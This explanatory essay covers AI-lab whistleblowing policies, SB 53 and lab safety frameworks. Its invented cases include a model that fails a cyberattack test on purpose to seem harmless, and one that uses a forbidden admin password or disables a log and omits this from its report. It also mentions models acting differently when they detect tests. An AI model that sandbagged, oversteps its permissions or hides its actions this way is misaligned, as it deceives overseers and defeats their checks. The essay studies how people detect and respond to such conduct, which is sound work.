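A company's whistleblowing policy can cover more than the law does. For its survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked five companies about their internal rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies cover credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. xAI's policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer.

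All four companies that answered said they accept anonymous reports and protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain. They also said their investigators can open a case against senior managers without management's permission. OpenAI and xAI set no deadline for acknowledging or resolving a report. OpenAI said it fully protects reports to outsiders when internal channels fail, but its explanation mentions only government agencies, though the question also covered journalists and civil-society groups.

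These are companies' descriptions of themselves. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign post, reported that only one of six companies had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic became the second around the end of that year. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public and pointed to Google's general code of conduct. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI staff, considers the code only a fragment of a policy.

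When companies publish their whistleblowing policies, outsiders can at least compare them. In *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies. Three received between 7 and 9 points for provisions specific to AI safety, and the other five received none. None of the eight received points for having an independent body regularly audit and certify their reporting system.

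The companies' wider safety frameworks are weaker than the best whistleblowing policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, was 20%. A company that copied the best governance practices among the 12 would have scored 75%, so the low scores aren't due to a lack of workable examples.

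Vague frameworks also weaken SB 53. The Act makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework, so any employee can safely report a breach. But most frameworks say that the company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". A company that considers pausing and then continues has therefore complied. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Dropping these pledges leaves employees with fewer violations to report.

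There is little evidence about how staff use these channels. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing how many reports it received or what happened to them, according to Transformer. In interviews for *Call on AI Companies*, current and former insiders often said they did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. The campaigners did not say what share of staff felt this way, and people who distrust a company may be more willing to talk to its critics.

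AIWI has since worked with Coventry University to open an anonymous survey of staff at six labs, and plans to publish a report. The survey covers which concerns staff have, what keeps them from speaking up and where they would report a concern. Respondents are self-selected, and the organisers can't fully verify where an anonymous person works, though they include questions that only someone inside a lab should be able to answer.

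The first official figures on warnings from AI workers should come from California. From January 2027, its attorney general must publish an annual report on the warnings received from employees under SB 53, with names and sensitive details removed. A low number could mean either that labs handle concerns well or that their staff are afraid to raise them.

A company's conduct can also weaken a good policy. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI and co-wrote the August article on Congress, told Transformer that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter after the group campaigned for companies to publish their policies.

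### Two weeks before a release

Suppose a researcher at a large lab in California runs a routine test of whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks. The model's written reasoning shows that it is failing on purpose so evaluators will rate it harmless. Managers call this a quirk and keep the release date, which is 14 days away. As far as the researcher can tell, nobody has broken a rule.

Section 1102.5 therefore offers no clear protection. SB 53 might, since testing models for dangerous abilities probably makes the researcher a covered employee. But the researcher would also need "reasonable cause to believe" that the model poses a catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. A model's deliberate failure on a test is evidence that it could evade control, but it doesn't show that more than 50 people could die in one incident. The Act also gives no probability at which a risk becomes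 "material", so the researcher and the company's lawyers could agree about the test result but still disagree about whether the risk meets the legal standard.

The deception might also count as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state. SB 53's definition covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out. This case might qualify because a routine hacking test has a different purpose. If the model had deceived only outside evaluators, the company could argue that it had not deceived the developer.

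Even if the incident qualifies, the company has 15 days to report it unless it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company could therefore release the model on day 14 and file the report on day 15. Under the Act's anonymous internal channel, the company only has to update the researcher once a month and its directors once a quarter, so both could hear nothing until after the launch.

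The legal position may improve when the model is released, because the company must then publish a summary of its risk assessments, and leaving out the deception might make that summary materially misleading. If so, any employee could report the violation, but customers would already be using the model.

Under the proposed federal act, the researcher wouldn't need to count possible deaths and could also go to a member of Congress. But the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and with two weeks left, the company could say it was still working on its response. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the research group CARMA (the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment), recommends deleting those words because they create an undefined extra hurdle. The bill does protect people who reasonably but mistakenly believe the company has failed to respond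 appropriately, so the hurdle is lower than it first appears.

A colleague in Paris might be better placed, because the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks could give that person reasonable grounds to suspect a breach where the researcher in California sees none. But the Directive allows an authority about three months to give feedback, so it wouldn't guarantee an answer before the launch either. A European court would also be unlikely to get the California researcher's American job back.

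Coverage also depends on the employer. By their own accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies that would cover this concern, while xAI's would apply only if the researcher could identify a violation. At any of these companies, the most direct step is to tell a superior who has the authority to delay the release. Under SB 53, a judge could order the company to keep the researcher in the job, but the Act's whistleblower section doesn't empower the judge to block the model's release.

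### Secrets, leaks and false claims

Companies worry that staff could use these laws to give away trade secrets. SB 53 and the federal bill partly address this by limiting who may receive a report, and neither expressly protects telling a newspaper or a rival. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a similar division for companies' own disclosures, in which regulators would get sensitive details through secure channels and the public would get summaries.

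Secrecy can also hide harm. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies' property rights in their algorithms often prevent anyone from checking them for discrimination, and she proposes whistleblower protection as one remedy. The same reasoning applies to safety test results that only the AI lab has seen.

Security is a stronger objection, as it is to publishing government test results. A researcher can describe a result without the method, but an official may need the method to judge whether the warning is true. A state hotline that also takes calls about unpaid wages is poorly suited to receiving a working exploit. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general's channel to guarantee confidentiality.

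Employers also fear that someone who expects to lose their job will invent a safety concern to gain protection. The laws limit this by requiring employees to reasonably believe the concern they report, and SB 53 lets a company discipline an employee for unrelated conduct. Because the company must support its reason with "clear and convincing" evidence, some companies will still settle weak claims. But a lighter burden would disadvantage employees, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

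Limiting who can receive protected warnings helps keep secrets, but it can also leave honest staff unprotected. SB 53 would not obviously protect an employee who warned METR, the outside evaluator in Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. LawAI notes that the Act doesn't protect the evaluators from retaliation either.

### A duty to listen

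A protected report can still lead to no action. According to LawAI, California's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general, who receives employees' reports, has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The researcher with the deceptive model could therefore follow SB 53's reporting process and keep the job, and the company could still release the model.

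Recipients also need the skill to judge the warnings they receive. A state lawyer reading about a model that fails tests on purpose might misjudge the report, as the SEC's examiners misjudged the warnings about Madoff. LawAI recommends giving both California offices access to specialist expertise.

Inside the labs, someone also needs the authority to delay a release. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. Under SB 53, directors must be briefed quarterly on employees' reports, but they don't have to respond to the substance, as the State Department must respond to a dissent, or convene a panel, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

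## Writing and receiving an AI warning: a worked case

When no law requires a lab to answer an employee's warning, its response may depend on how the employee writes the warning and what the lab decided before receiving it.

This case is invented. An evaluator at a frontier lab gives an unreleased model 200 test tasks on a simulated company network. The instructions forbid certain actions, such as using an administrator's password. In six runs, the model takes a forbidden action and omits it from its final report. It is 10 May, and the meeting to decide on release is in ten days.

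### The same warning, written twice

An evaluator in a hurry might send this:

> I'm very concerned that the new model is showing deceptive behaviour, which could pose a serious risk if we release it. I think we need to seriously consider whether it's ready.

All of this may be true, but "deceptive behaviour" might mean one odd sentence or a consistent pattern, and "could" covers any probability above zero. The executive chairing the meeting can also satisfy the request by thinking about it for a minute.

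With an hour's more work, the evaluator could send this instead:

> In 6 of 200 test runs, the new model did something its instructions forbid and left it out of its report. It used an administrator's password in four runs and switched off a log in two. I have attached the transcripts. If we release the model as planned, I think there is a 20% chance (range 5% to 40%) that this behaviour will cause a serious security incident at a customer within 90 days. The step from test runs to customers is my own judgement. I may be wrong if the model misread its instructions, or if it behaves better on realistic work. I would change my mind if 600 new runs, built from real past tasks, produced three or fewer hidden actions. The security team can do those runs in six days, and an outside evaluator who already has a confidentiality agreement with us can read the transcripts. I am asking you to order this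 test, which costs about $50,000, and not to approve release without the result. If the model fails, I will ask for a three-week delay, which the product team says would cost $6 million. I need an answer by noon on 12 May for the test to finish in time.

The evaluator has separated what happened from what might happen, so the executive can accept the count of six and still question the 20% estimate. The evaluator also starts with a cheap request, a $50,000 test that the executive has little reason to reject even if they would refuse a three-week delay on this evidence.

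### Putting a number on "serious"

Words like "serious possibility" convey little about probability, as Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, learned in March 1951. His office had just written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility", and a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

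Kent and a colleague drew up a table of five expressions, each with a percentage and a margin. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant about 75%, and "probably not" about 30%. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", mostly won, and according to a later CIA introduction to his essay (1964), his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail".

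Research has given him more support. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues published a study in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. The panel defines "very likely" as above 90%, but readers generally interpreted its expressions as closer to 50% than it intended. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's definitions when the sentences also gave the numbers.

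Labs still state their confidence in undefined terms. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of defeating its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to attack them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had "moderate confidence" it would succeed, and that it did so in October. Nobody can say whether it had been too cautious, because "moderate confidence" might have meant 50% or 80%.

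The evaluator's range of 5% to 40% shows how far the 20% estimate might move after another week's work. If no test could change that estimate, the executive might as well decide now. An evaluator with no basis for a number should follow Kent's rule and call the danger "possible", but still ask for the test.

### What 6 in 200 can show

Six in 200 is 3%, but another 200 runs would probably give a different count. A 95% interval allows for that kind of luck. The Wilson formula, which handles rare events better than the simplest textbook method, is:

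(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.03), n is the number of runs (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 1.4% to 6.4%. If customers gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a day, it would hide a forbidden action in 140 to 640 of them.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the tasks that matter. The second assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this sandbagging and recommends using a cautious upper estimate if testers can't overcome it. Suppose the model recognised 100 of the 200 runs as tests and behaved well in all 100. The six failures then came from the other 100 runs, so the expected failure rate with customers who don't look like testers is 6%, with an interval of 2.8% to 12.5%.

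The error can also go the other way, because evaluators often design tasks to tempt a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that invited models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and the newer Astra in none. OpenAI added that these runs left out its usual cyber safeguards and did not represent normal use. A count of zero also has a confidence interval, which would reach almost 2% for zero attempts in 200 runs.

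The runs may also not be independent. If the evaluator ran 20 scenarios ten times each, and all six hidden actions came from one scenario, the evidence is closer to one bad scenario in 20. The interval for the share of bad scenarios is then about 1% to 24%. The evaluator may also have missed some hidden actions. If the checks detect two in three, there were probably about nine in total.

### Hiding or carelessness?

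The executive also can't learn from the interval why the model left things out. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst, addressed a similar problem in a warning manual she wrote in the early 1970s, later published in shortened form as *Anticipating Surprise*. She recommended that analysts draw up indicator lists before a crisis, setting out what an enemy would probably do if it were preparing to attack. Analysts base these lists on logic, the enemy's military doctrine and its conduct in earlier crises. Grabo did not think they could judge whether an attack was coming by counting the indicators that had appeared, because armies do many of the same things for an exercise.

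An item is therefore useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. The evaluator could write this list before anyone reads the 600 new transcripts:

| What to look for | If the model is hiding its actions | If its reports are careless |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions it leaves out | Mostly forbidden ones | Harmless ones just as often |
| What it does when told that nobody reads the logs | Breaks the rules more often | Much the same |
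| What it writes while reasoning | Mentions avoiding detection | Doesn't mention it |
| What it answers when asked directly | Denies the action | Admits it |

A capable model might leave signs of a problem out of its reasoning, so the third row can count against the model but can't clear it. The evidence for such lists is mostly professional experience. In a trial published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested a related method, weighing evidence against competing explanations, with 50 intelligence analysts. The results on bias were mixed, and the method may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent. The list probably won't make a poor analyst a good one, but it's worth an hour because it stops people from deciding afterwards what would have counted as evidence.

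### The executive's ten days

The executive doesn't yet know whether the evaluator is right, and can still set up a fair decision.

| By | What the executive does | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Gives the 600 runs to a team that built neither the model nor the first tests | Evidence that outside testers find flaws labs have missed |
| 12 May | Writes down which result will stop the release | Evidence for fixing the criterion first; the number is a judgement |
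| 12 May | Decides that a late or unclear result also stops it | Judgement, drawn from accidents such as Challenger |
| 19 May | Answers the evaluator in writing | Mostly judgement, with some support from workplace surveys |
| 20 May | Records any remaining disagreement and the evaluator's probability | Judgement; the benefit comes only after many cases |

Charnock and colleagues give examples of what independent testers can find. In one, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing that takes three weeks would not be finished in time for a meeting ten days away, so a lab has to arrange access for outside testers before it needs them.

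The best evidence for setting the threshold first comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials funded by the US heart institute before and after 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials reported a benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones. Other things changed too, but a gap that large suggests that researchers who could choose their criterion afterwards often found one their treatment met.

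The executive adopts the evaluator's threshold, so the model passes with three or fewer hidden actions in 600 runs. If its true rate is 1.4%, the bottom of the original interval, it has about a 3% chance of passing. If its true rate is 0.2%, it has about a 97% chance. These chances can be calculated for any threshold, but someone still has to judge how much concealment customers can tolerate. Engineers also shouldn't train the model on the six failures before the test, because it might then pass by having learned to hide its actions better.

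If a serious incident would cost the company $60 million, the cost-loss rule justifies a $6 million delay when the chance of an incident is above 10%. The evaluator's range extends both above and below 10%, so the test is worth its price.

Putting the burden of proof on those who want to release the model means that it stays unreleased if the security team runs out of time. The Challenger engineers faced the opposite rule. OpenAI also adopted a cautious default for its internal monitoring, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Requiring proof before release will sometimes delay a model by mistake. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would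 still fail the 600-run test about 3% of the time, so mistaken delays would cost an average of about $200,000 per such model.

The executive's written answer should say where they disagree with the evaluator. If they doubt the count, the evaluator needs to provide better evidence. If they accept both the count and the 20% but still want to release, they consider something else more important than the danger, and more transcripts won't help. The evaluator would then have to go to the board or use one of the legal routes.

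If the company releases the model, somebody should check after 90 days whether an incident occurred. One outcome can't show whether the 20% estimate was right. But if the company recorded 20 such warnings and released every model unchanged, it should see about four incidents. Many more or fewer would show that its evaluators' estimates needed correcting.

### How agreed triggers fail

The executive had two days to invent a rule. Labs try to avoid this by setting triggers, where they commit in advance to a particular response if a model reaches a particular level of ability. Their safety frameworks consist largely of these triggers.

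People may disagree about what a trigger means. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this meant progress in AI itself, while others thought it meant the productivity of researchers, which could double without doubling progress. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI itself (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind, by contrast, made a threshold less specific. Stelling and colleagues found that it had replaced a threshold that gave doubling as an example with one that mentions only "substantially accelerating" progress.

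OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and let some of the rest continue. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

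Someone who takes "halt" literally could say that OpenAI broke its own rule. OpenAI could reply that the rule requires a halt only until it has specified safeguards, and that it announced stricter controls the same day. The text allows both readings. The trigger had some effect, since the company held back a significant amount of Astra work for weeks. But the Hugging Face break-in had already led it to pause some training, so the framework wasn't the only reason for the restraint.

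OpenAI also began rewriting the framework that month. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening, and the added monitoring fits that description. But it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that it revises just as its product crosses it. Fortune (2025) reported that in an earlier revision, in April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one.

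Anthropic's revisions are a clearer case of loosening. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic dropped the requirement that the security standard for that level cover sophisticated insiders. Its original policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

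Anthropic (2026) explained that its preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave another reason, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

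The ambiguity is a problem, but a trigger can specify in advance how to treat a model that may have crossed a line. Anthropic itself had added safeguards when it wasn't sure whether a model had done so. Neither such a rule nor better tests would answer the argument about competitors.

Triggers also fail when the people who see the evidence can't act on it. If OpenAI's leaders overrule its safety group, a board committee can reverse them, though it would first have to learn of the disagreement. In the invented case, the executive could deal with all these weaknesses in a short rule:

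> If the security team finds four or more hidden forbidden actions in 600 runs, or hasn't finished by 19 May, we will not release the model. Only the board's safety committee can override this, and it must give its reasons in writing. Any change to this rule applies from the next model onwards.

Delaying changes until the next model is a judgement call, and it would leave the company stuck for a while with a rule it had found to be mistaken. The override is for that situation.

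A company can also pause without a trigger. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The pause depended on its executives' view of the danger at the time, and an employee who wanted another pause would have to persuade them again.
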